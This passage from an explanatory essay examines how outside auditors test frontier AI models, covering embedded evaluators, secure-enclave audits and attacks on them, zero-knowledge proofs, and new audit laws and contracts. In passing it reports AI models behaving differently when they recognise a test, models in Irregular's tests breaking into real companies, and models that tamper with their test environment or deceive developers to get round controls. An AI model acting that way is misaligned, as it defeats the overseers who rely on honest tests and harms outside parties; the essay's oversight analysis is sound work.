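- access to the same systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do similar risk assessments, except for customers' sensitive data;
- several evaluation organisations at each company, which can say where they disagree with one another and with its staff;
- direct contact with the company's board, and a time limit on redactions, which may protect only such things as trade secrets, privacy and security;
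- protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues after an unflattering report.

Evaluators have a stake in these terms. Transluce founded and chairs the forum, and staff from Transluce and METR signed the letter. But the letter would also bar evaluators from doing other significant business with the companies that host them, which could cost some evaluators a lot of money.

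Anthropic's arrangement with METR is closer to the letter than OpenAI's pilot. Anthropic says it wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, because it can't show the public everything. OpenAI gives assessors what they need for each evaluation. For example, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can sample the model at different stages and choose what to investigate within that run.

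Goodfire seems to fit the letter least well. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the work looked a lot like a contract job. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal supports Goodfire's independence, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

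By 4 December, Apollo Research was complaining about its access. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed the project, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the company's models can act against users or whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot, had warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if nobody acted on their findings.

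A narrow scope can be reasonable. It exposes fewer secrets, and Apollo itself favours organising an audit around a developer's specific safety claims. At OpenAI, for example, it is testing the claim that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers. A claim like that helps determine which records an auditor needs. If the developer refuses to provide them, it shouldn't cite the audit as support for the claim.

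### The developer can read the questions

An auditor that tests a model through the developer's interface has to send its questions to the developer. A developer that keeps the questions could train its next model to pass, and could also work out what worries the auditor and prepare its explanations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes having to send the questions as half of a dilemma, since the obvious alternative is for the developer to hand over the weights, which almost never happens.

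Auditors can't easily check whether a developer has kept a promise not to log their work, like the one UK AISI asks for. But a developer that kept no logs at all would struggle to notice a stolen account. As a compromise, the developer could let its security team see when, where and how heavily an account was used, and keep the text of the auditor's questions from everyone who trains models. This still relies on the developer's honesty, but several people would have to cooperate to violate the arrangement.

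Auditors can partly protect themselves by writing new questions for each audit, but this is expensive and makes it harder to compare models over time. They could reuse some old questions for comparison and give those results less weight. If a model did much better on the old questions than on equally hard new ones, that would suggest it had been trained on the old ones.

Google and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, have tried a technical solution. They tested Gemini on questions that Google couldn't see, using protected hardware.

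### Testing one model and releasing another

An auditor using an interface sees only a model's name and some answers, and has to trust that the public will get the same model. Mismatches are probably more often innocent than fraudulent, because developers often adjust a model and its safeguards until shortly before release. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. Transformer concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

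The simplest way to check that the released model behaves like the audited one is to repeat some of the tests. Suppose the audited model refused 95% of 400 dangerous requests, but the released model refused only 88% of them. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large. But 400 requests couldn't reliably reveal a drop from 95% to 94%, and they would probably miss a change that affected only a few unusual prompts.

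A gap between the original and repeat test results can have several possible causes, as when Epoch AI retested o3 on FrontierMath and got a lower score. A repeat test can show that something has changed, but the auditor may need the developer's records to find out what. The repeat test also comes too late to influence the release.

A developer could also publish a hash of the weights, a short code that would almost certainly change if even one weight changed. This commits the developer to a particular file, but it doesn't prove that the server is running that file when it answers queries. Because neither auditors nor customers can inspect the server, that proof would have to come from the hardware.

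Embedded auditors can look at release records and ask the engineers what changed. This is probably the most practical check available now, but it only works if the auditors are still there when the developer makes its last changes, and a six-week pilot could easily end before then.

Even the right model may behave differently for an auditor. Apollo Research cites models' awareness of being tested as one reason that examining only the final version before release isn't enough. An interface used only by auditors could make this worse if models could recognise it, for example by an unusual set of tools. Auditors can reduce the problem by making their tests look like ordinary use and by reading records of what models did in real work, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

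### What a developer can leave out

A developer can also give an auditor the right model but withhold some functions or records. The auditor may not know what is missing, especially if the developer chose the data.

METR checked this at OpenAI by picking 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and trying to match each one to the transcript of the agent that wrote it. From the results, METR estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A sample of 100 is large enough for this, because if an auditor can trace all 100, the true share of untraceable messages is probably below 3%.

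The method requires two sets of records that should agree. OpenAI supplied both sets to METR, so it could have removed the same agents from each. There is no sign that it tried, and doing so would have been much harder than leaving out some transcripts, because the removals would have had to be consistent across thousands of messages that referred to one another.

Auditors have also gained the right to disclose what they weren't given. Apollo Research calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to its agreement with OpenAI. METR's October assessment of Anthropic included a table of the important evidence that METR could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said its redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they removed.

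An auditor can judge redactions better if it sees both the redacted and unredacted versions of a document. In an earlier trial, Anthropic gave METR both versions of a draft report on whether Anthropic's models might sabotage people's work (METR, 2025). METR could then check whether the public version left out anything that weakened the company's argument.

Conversations are harder to use as evidence. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. The rule protects readers from rumors, but an employee's warning about a problem that left no written trace might never reach the public, although the auditor would know where to look.

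None of these rights guarantees that an auditor will be invited back. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the forum's standard for evaluations, AEF-1, doesn't stop a developer from using future access to influence a current report. He imagines an evaluator who fears losing both the next invitation and a job offer if the report is anything less than glowing.

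This problem is inherent in structured access, because a developer that can cut off a thief can also cut off a critic. A contract could let the developer suspend an account immediately if it suspected a breach, but require it to restore the account within a few days unless an outside arbitrator agreed that the danger was real. The developer could also commit to several audits in advance, so that one harsh report wouldn't end the relationship. OpenAI has a procedure for resolving disputes with its assessors, but no leading developer appears to have publicly promised an auditor access to its future models whatever the auditor finds.

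## Secure enclaves: running audits inside protected hardware

Under structured access, the developer can read the auditor's questions, and the auditor can't be sure which model is answering them. Protected hardware might solve both problems. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current audit arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy, which makes evaluations harder to trust.

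A secure enclave (or trusted execution environment) is an area of a processor designed to stop the machine's operator from reading or altering its contents. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The chip can also sign an attestation, a statement about which program is running inside. A developer could therefore put its model's weights into an enclave and an auditor could add its questions without either seeing the other's material.

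### How an enclave audit works

Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe a procedure that goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the auditor agree on a program that will load the model, ask it the questions and release a particular result. Each can practise with a fake version of the other's material.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud machine. As each layer of software loads, the chip records its hash, and it signs the hashes with a secret key. The chip's maker publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.
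3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it approved. The attestation has to include a random number that the checker has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one.
4. Only then does each side send in its weights or questions, encrypted so that only this enclave can read them. A developer could also load the encrypted weights earlier and release just the key at this point.
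5. The program runs and sends out the agreed result, and the enclave shuts down.

Whoever starts the enclave can switch it off but has no other special powers over it.

An attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program does only what it is supposed to do. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* warns that the company's protection doesn't stop software inside the enclave from logging the data it handles. Both sides therefore need to read the code beforehand. They also need to be able to build an identical file from the source, or they won't know whether the hash in the attestation matches the code they read.

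Reading the code can expose secrets, since a developer's code for running a model can reveal the model's design and an auditor's code can reveal the auditor's methods. Trask and colleagues suggest letting each side hide parts of its code, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. The list would include multiplying two grids of numbers but not opening a network connection.

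The program could also publish a hash of the weights it tested. If the developer then ran its public model in enclaves that attested to the same hash, outsiders could confirm that the public model was the audited one.

### What the result gives away

Suppose an auditor has written 500 multiple-choice questions about making pathogens, and the program releases only the number of correct answers. The model gets 310 right, or 62%. The auditor learns almost nothing else about the weights, and the developer doesn't see the questions. The score can be any whole number from 0 to 500, so it carries at most about nine bits (log₂ 501 ≈ 9), as much as nine yes-or-no answers.

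Repeated runs could reveal much more. A dishonest developer could submit a doctored model that answers only questions that mention anthrax. If the model answered 40 questions correctly, the developer would know that at least 40 were about anthrax, and it could try other pathogens until it knew roughly what the test covered. The auditor can prevent this by limiting the number of runs and withholding scores until the audit ends. Rounding scores to the nearest five percentage points would also obscure these counts. The auditor would lose little precision, because a score of 62% on a 500-question test already has a margin of error of about four points either way.

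Auditors often need more than a total score, though. The total doesn't show whether the model refused a question, misunderstood it or recognised the test. Some tests also need an expert to mark written answers. If those answers leave the enclave, the auditor again has dangerous transcripts to protect.

Hiding the auditor's questions from the developer is riskier with a helpful-only model, which has its safeguards off. The developer can't tell whether the auditor is testing the model or asking it for help with a weapon. An enclave that released written answers would let a malicious auditor use a dangerous model in private. For these models, the program should release only scores, or the developer should let the auditor read a small sample of answers under supervision.

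### Pilots with GPT-2 and Gemini

OpenMined, a nonprofit, develops PySyft, software that lets organisations run approved programs on one another's private data. In 2024 it tried an enclave evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used stand-ins for the secret material. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of a biology dataset replaced the institute's questions.

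The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the material, running the model and returning the results took 71 seconds. The participants spent the other 27 minutes, approximately, preparing and approving a very simple program. A real audit would involve far more code and probably several lawyers. Trask, Messing and colleagues likewise found in 2026 that legal agreements and code review had become the main bottleneck.

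In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced that it had run the first such test with real secrets on both sides. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, and it ran on a single NVIDIA H100 chip in Google's cloud. AVERI tested it with questions that no model had ever processed, supplied by MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks. The questions covered topics such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own questions about harmful content.

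AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers, so full answers left the enclave, not just scores. Trask and colleagues don't say how many questions the evaluators asked or how the model performed. The pilot therefore shows that two organisations can complete the procedure, but not that anyone learned something new about Gemini from the audit.

Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, told the public that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." The technical report gives several reasons to qualify this:

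- Some of Google's code for running the model was proprietary, and rewriting it would have taken too long, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
- Outsiders can't reproduce the exact build of the operating system, because building it requires private signing keys.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

Google also owned the machine. In theory, an enclave protects its users unless the cloud company and the chip maker collude, but here the cloud company was also the developer that wasn't supposed to see the questions. There is no sign that Google tried to look. The pilot probably protected well against accidents, such as test questions ending up in a log and later in training data. Such accidents seem common, since Trask and colleagues cite a study that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in about half of 31 models. But AVERI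 had to rely on Google's honesty to prevent a deliberate leak.

The 2024 pilot separated the parties better. It ran in Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and NVIDIA checked the attestation, so neither Anthropic nor the UK institute controlled the machine. But OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot had no secrets to protect. A more convincing pilot would use a neutral cloud, a secret model and secret questions. NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations and plans to use the lessons in voluntary standards.

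### Anthropic's design for confidential inference

Anthropic has also worked on enclaves for running models, mainly to protect its weights and its customers' data. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic, describes a design for such a system and analyzes its risks.

In the design, the weights stay encrypted until an enclave proves that it is running approved code. A key server then releases the decryption key only to that enclave. For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests a developer might keep the weights inside enclaves from the start of training, so even its own staff couldn't copy them. An auditor could use a model protected this way without creating another place it could be stolen from.

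The paper covers only inference, which means running a finished model. It leaves out fine-tuning and research on a model's internals, which are much of what auditors want grey-box and white-box access for. Enclaves could support this work too, but the developer would have to approve programs that change the weights or read activations. Those programs are harder to check than one that only counts correct answers.

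### How much enclaves slow a model down

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with its protection on and off. The tests used B200 chips, a newer generation than the H100s in the pilots.

| Task | Slowdown with protection on |
|---|---|
| Running a model on one chip, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Running a model on one chip, standard software | 35–39% |
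| Running a model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Running a model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

The protection hardly affects the calculations inside a chip, but it slows down communication because the machine encrypts every command and all data travelling to or from the chip. Each command takes about 12 millionths of a second longer. In an artificial test with about 181 commands per step, the protection made each step 2.4 times as long. With the commands bundled together, each step took only 4% longer.

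These figures suggest that protecting most audit work would add little overhead. Even the 16 gigabytes of activations from the earlier example would take less than two seconds to move off a chip at the speed Asad and Grunseid measured. Both work for Confidential.ai, which appears to sell this kind of protection, but they published their method in detail and included the unflattering results for standard software.

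The tests did not cover how long the machine takes to start up and produce an attestation, or what happens when a model is too big for one machine. In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that enclave evaluations would need to become much more efficient before they could work for frontier models. The new measurements largely resolve that concern for models that fit on one machine, the largest of which had 397 billion weights in the tests. Larger models need several machines working together, which also creates a security problem because, according to the report on the 2024 pilot, the timing of messages between chips could reveal secrets about the model.

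### TEE.fail and other attacks

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on recent Intel and AMD server chips. They put a device between a processor and its memory and recorded the encrypted data passing through (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, *TEE.fail*, 2026). These chips encrypt the same data in the same way each time, so someone watching can recognise repeated values without decrypting them. The researchers worked out secret keys from these patterns.

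The most damaging was the key that an Intel chip's attestations depend on. With it, the researchers could produce a valid attestation for a program running without protection. They could also pass off an attestation from an NVIDIA chip in another computer as their own. An auditor could check such an attestation, find nothing wrong and send its questions to a machine whose owner could read them. A developer whose model ran on someone else's machine could have its weights stolen in the same way.

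The attackers needed physical access to the computer and control of its operating system, but their equipment, much of it second-hand, cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000. Two similar attacks from the same autumn, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on computers with an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*.

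The chip makers replied that their products were never meant to withstand such physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirmed that these attacks are out of scope, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) said the company planned no fix. Intel also told the researchers that a software update couldn't change how its current chips encrypt memory. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objected that physical access is exactly what enclaves are supposed to protect against.

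Who is right depends on who owns the machine. If a neutral cloud company runs the audit in a guarded data centre, neither the developer nor the auditor can easily get near the hardware, and the chip makers' answer is reasonable. If the developer runs it in its own building, the objection is serious, because the developer has the access the attack requires. The Gemini pilot ran this way and used TDX, the Intel technology whose attestations the researchers had forged.

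Physical attacks on enclaves also matter for protecting weights from outsiders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that RAND's two highest security levels call for enclaves protected against such attacks. Intel and AMD don't promise this protection for their server chips, so a developer would have to supply it by using guards and locked server rooms.

In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack that needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that it used only software to give a malicious cloud company full access to supposedly protected memory on AMD's server chips. The attack could also forge attestations. Physical security at the data center does not prevent such an attack if the cloud company itself is the attacker.

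Researchers have also shown that someone who controls the host machine can sometimes trace which parts of memory a protected program uses, even if they can't read the contents. AMD's *TDXRay* treats this as a known limitation and advises programmers to write code whose behaviour doesn't depend on secret data. That advice suits short pieces of encryption code but is much harder to follow for all the software that runs a large language model.

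Defences have improved somewhat. Chuang and colleagues report that some users of enclaves now verify that a chip is in a trusted data centre, or accept only chips on an approved list. In December 2025, AMD released fixes for a different physical attack, even though it considered that attack out of scope too (AMD, *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*). The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* describes a research programme on protecting weights without making models slower or less reliable. An auditor should probably insist on a location check, although this helps only if the auditor trusts the company that owns the building.

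### Proofs that need no special chip

Auditors can use cryptography to check some claims without trusting any hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For example, a developer could prove that a secret model gave a particular answer to a particular question, and the auditor could check the proof on an ordinary computer.

ZkAudit, which Suppakit Waiwitlikhit, Daniel Kang and colleagues published in 2024, applies this idea to training as well. The developer first publishes commitments to its training data and weights, which keep the contents secret but prevent the developer from changing them later. It also publishes a proof that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can then ask a question about the data, such as whether it includes a certain copyrighted image. The developer works out the answer privately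 and publishes it with another proof.

ZkAudit can answer questions about what went into a model's training, which an enclave test of the finished model can't show. But Waiwitlikhit and colleagues demonstrated it on image classifiers and simple recommender systems, which are tiny compared with a leading language model. The method also reveals the model's architecture, though it keeps the weights secret.

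The main obstacle is cost, because the developer has to do a large amount of extra calculation for every step it proves. A system called zkLLM (2024) took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a language model with 13 billion weights. Another, zkGPT (2025), needed just under 25 seconds for GPT-2, which normally runs in a fraction of a second. At 15 minutes each, proving the answers to the 500 pathogen questions would take

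500 × 15 minutes = 125 hours

or just over five days. An enclave would add a few per cent to the normal running time.

The auditor could save time by asking for proofs of only a random sample. If the developer had faked a tenth of the 500 answers, proofs of 20 random answers would take five hours and expose the fraud about 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). The same sample would probably miss the fraud if the developer had faked only five answers.

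A zero-knowledge proof also can't hide the auditor's questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them, so these proofs suit claims about training data better than secret tests. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without decrypting it, could in principle keep the questions secret, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet fast enough for AI models.

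Brundage and colleagues want more research on a related idea, proof of training, in which a developer accounts for how it used its computing power. This could help rule out a hidden model that the developer trained and kept from the auditors. In one version, the developer saves snapshots during training, and a checker reruns a few randomly chosen stretches to see if they lead from one snapshot to the next. This takes far less computation than a full cryptographic proof but is less certain, and researchers have found ways to fool early versions.

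### What enclaves can't do

Enclaves run programs, so they don't help an auditor interview engineers or find a document the developer has left out. Embedded auditors can do both. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluations but thought they weren't yet feasible, which made enclaves look attractive for remote work. Now that METR and others have moved into developers' offices, an enclave could help them mainly by hiding their questions from the developer.

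Better hardware wouldn't correct an auditor's incentives. If Gujarat's pollution meters had signed their own readings, auditors would have found it harder to invent numbers. But an auditor who wants to please a developer can still choose easy questions or describe a bad score favorably, and the chip will sign the results whether the test is weak or good.

An enclave also does little to stop an AI agent inside it from reaching other systems, because it is designed to keep outsiders from looking in. If Irregular had run its hacking tests in an enclave with the same open network connection, the models could still have attacked real companies. The developer might also have been slower to notice, because its staff couldn't have watched what the models were doing. A monitor would have to run inside the enclave as part of the agreed program, or check the traffic leaving it.

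Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a misbehaving model automatically. If the model tampered with its weights or its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But the chip records the hashes as the software loads, and they also warn that someone with a login could alter the code after the chip had signed it. Catching a model this way would therefore require repeated checks while it ran. Even then, a model could attack someone through an open connection without changing its environment.

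Both sides also have to trust the chip maker. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA control the keys that certify their chips as genuine, and outsiders can't inspect some of the chips' lowest-level software. Trask and colleagues argue that this software is the same for every customer, so a cloud company can't alter it to target one of them. But someone who stole a certification key, or a government that forced the manufacturer to use one, could still target a single audit by certifying a fake chip. An American auditor testing an American model might accept that risk, but a Chinese regulator might not.

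## Laws, contracts and accreditation

Auditors can use an interface or have their tests run in an enclave only if the developer agrees. A law could require developers to give auditors access, and laws and contracts can also set rules for auditors. But as of December 2026, most developers' commitments to outside audits were voluntary, and the first American law to require annual audits would not impose that requirement until 2028.

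| | What it provides for | Force | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | "Sufficient access" for outside evaluators | Commitment by companies that sign | Since July 2025 |
| US executive order | 30 days' early access for the government and some infrastructure operators | Voluntary | Since June 2026 |
| White House accord | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Voluntary | Companies to hire one by 31 December 2026 |
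| Illinois law | An independent audit every year | Legal duty on large developers | From January 2028 |
| California laws | A register of AI auditors and standards for them | Legal duty on auditors | Signed September 2026 |

### "Sufficient access" in Europe

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for dangerous capabilities, attack them to find weaknesses and assess the wider risks. A code of practice sets out how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign it promise to give independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", as *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* notes. Where appropriate, this includes access to a model's internals and to a version without its safeguards.

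There is no agreed definition of "sufficient" or "appropriate" here. The code is more useful on time, because a rushed evaluator can cite its specific figure of 20 business days. An evaluator given only black-box access has a weaker complaint, because the developer can reply that this access was sufficient for the test it had in mind.

The RUSI paper also leaves sufficient access undefined, but it recommends working out what access each type of evaluation needs. That seems more promising than setting a single minimum for all evaluations. A team looking for hidden abilities may need to fine-tune the model, while a team measuring how often a released model refuses dangerous requests probably doesn't. The paper also warns that the EU, the UK and others could each settle on a different definition, so evaluators working across borders would face contradictory requirements.

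### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the work.

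Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the clause on auditors. Companies are to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended." An auditor could therefore give a good report to a company whose controls worked as intended but were too weak. The clause also does not specify what the auditor can see, what it can publish or how it should protect what it learns.

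The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Mascellino reports that Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted, however, that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

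On 3 December, the White House published the accord's first deadlines, which the companies had agreed to. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that by 31 December each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

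The companies have promised to hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards. The auditors could use that month to point out gaps in the drafts, but they would then be auditing rules they had helped to write. It is also unclear whether existing arrangements count towards the promise. Anthropic already has a METR team in its offices, but METR takes no fees, so Anthropic hasn't hired it in the usual sense.

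The government wants early access for itself too. In June, Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the government and certain operators of critical infrastructure access to models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Infrastructure operators have good reason to want a head start on fixing their systems, but each operator given access is another target for thieves, and most have never had to protect an unreleased model.

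The framework for these government reviews was still confidential in September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but that doesn't justify hiding the rules on who gets access and how they must protect it.

### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits of frontier AI developers. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed its law on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Capitol News Illinois reports that New York required only one audit, when a developer first became large enough for its law to apply.

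The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each developer must write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether it complies with the part of the Act that sets this requirement.

Because the developer writes its own framework, the audit could amount to checking whether the developer followed its own rules. But the same part of the Act forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took that prohibition seriously would have to check whether a company's reassuring claims were true, which is much closer to what METR does. The Act doesn't specify how far the auditor should go, and a developer choosing between auditors' bids may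 prefer one based on the narrower reading.

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The word "materials" clearly covers documents, but it is less clear whether it covers using the model or interviewing staff, which may be what an auditor needs most. Giving a model to an outsider mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deploying it under the Act, so a developer can let an auditor test it before release without first publishing its transparency report.

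Developers may require auditors to work on site, and may impose "restrictions on note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials." This is structured access, with a legal right to enter and inspect. But an auditor who can't take notes will have trouble defending a finding that the developer disputes. The developer must keep the unredacted report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward, but the audit provisions don't require anyone to keep the auditor's working papers. One solution would be to store the notes on the developer's premises in an archive that neither side could open or delete alone.

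The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can. The state's attorney general also gets the redacted copy and can request more access, but the developer can still redact material for the same reasons. The officials who enforce the law may therefore never read the passages that would show a violation. Yet the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to have some.

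The Act's rules on independence are stricter than the accord's. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on its findings. The Act doesn't define a financial interest. An investor with stakes in both companies, as Sequoia has in Irregular and OpenAI, probably doesn't give either company an interest in the other. It's less clear whether an auditor that relies on a developer's free credits has a financial interest in that developer. The developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which was the main weakness of the pollution audits in Gujarat.

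A federal rule could eventually replace Illinois's requirements. The state can accept compliance with federal law or guidance instead, but only if that law or guidance requires equivalent audits and incident reports. The current accord is unlikely to qualify because it creates no requirements.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

California is regulating auditors before it requires developers to use them. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September, CIO Dive reports. One creates a state register and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*. The other requires a state agency to set standards, with help from working groups, for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI models. Virginia has ordered a study of how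 to license such organisations, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois and California bills, so it has reason to present them favourably.

MLex (2026) describes California's laws as a first step that builds infrastructure for later audit requirements. This order makes sense because a state that required audits first might have to accept whatever audits the market could supply quickly. But until audits are required, a careless developer can avoid registered auditors by not having an audit.

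An earlier draft of the register bill would also have barred an auditor from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed it in the previous 12 months (Plural Policy). Committee amendments tightened these limits, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Rules like these address the problem behind the KPMG scandal.

### What a contract can require of an auditor

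The Illinois Act mostly lets the developer decide what security to require of an auditor, so contracts will set the details. The RUSI paper suggests a long list of contract terms, most of them familiar from other industries. They include a security assessment before the auditor gets access, duties to report breaches, fixed expiry dates, and destruction of the data afterwards.

A security assessment is useful only for the systems it covers. A thief took METR's key from a server that METR's certificate didn't cover. A contract should therefore cover every machine that holds a login or a transcript, including home computers and the laptops of outside experts who grade the answers.

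Expiry dates are the easiest term to enforce, because the developer's servers can switch an account off automatically. Data destruction is much harder to check. An auditor can certify that it deleted its transcripts, but the developer can't confirm that nobody kept a copy. A contract also needs to let the auditor keep its evidence until any dispute about the findings is over.

Some of the suggested terms could cause trouble if lawyers drafted them broadly:

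- The paper would ban "distillation-style" logging, meaning the collection of a model's answers to train an imitation. But auditors have to collect answers to analyse them. The ban should cover what they do with the answers and where they store them.
- It also lists non-compete clauses for intellectual property. A clause against passing one developer's methods to another is reasonable, but one against working for competitors would be disastrous in such a small field.
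- An auditor that found a dangerous capability would have to tell the developer within a set number of hours. The developer needs to know first, because it can fix the problem. If the contract also forbids the auditor from telling anyone else, though, a developer could simply ignore the warning. The contract could name a government body that the auditor may tell as well.

The list also has no separate controls for model manipulation, even though the paper rates changing a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access. Under jailbreaks, the paper suggests that auditors fine-tune models in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment. This would cover part of the problem.

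The contract terms protect the developer's secrets and the model but not outsiders, which is a more serious omission. Irregular could have complied with all the terms and still let Claude and Gemini break into other companies, because none required anyone to check that the test network was isolated. A contract should specify who tests the network before each round, who watches it during the round, and who can stop the test.

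### When someone has to report a breach

Most reporting deadlines start when someone discovers the problem. IDScan took about five months to discover its intruder, so a promise of notice within 24 hours would have made little difference to most of the people affected. Contracts can shorten the delay only if they require monitoring that would find a breach.

The Illinois General Assembly gave developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a spy copied the weights from an auditor's computer, the developer might not have to report it under this provision until someone got hurt, and the weights could have spread further by then.

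The break-ins during Irregular's tests probably wouldn't have counted either. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below the Act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic loss. The Act also covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. These limits spare officials many minor reports, but they also mean that the state would not have learned about the most instructive failures of 2026 from reports under the Act.

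Contracts can fill some of the gap, but developers and evaluators need to notify each other. An earlier warning from Anthropic might have led AISI to postpone its tests in July, and AISI could have told OpenAI sooner when the tests went wrong. An evaluator's confidentiality terms should allow it to warn other evaluators about a fault at once, and to contact a company that its tests have harmed, without waiting for a client to approve a public statement.

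### Penalties after the event

Leaks sometimes have legal consequences, such as IDScan's lawsuits and ChoicePoint's settlement. But ChoicePoint's compensation came to only about $31 per person affected, and the fraudsters already had the records by then.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general can bring a case, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. For the smallest developer that the audit rules cover, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. Suppose a company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of getting caught. Its expected fine is then

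0.2 × $1 million = $200,000

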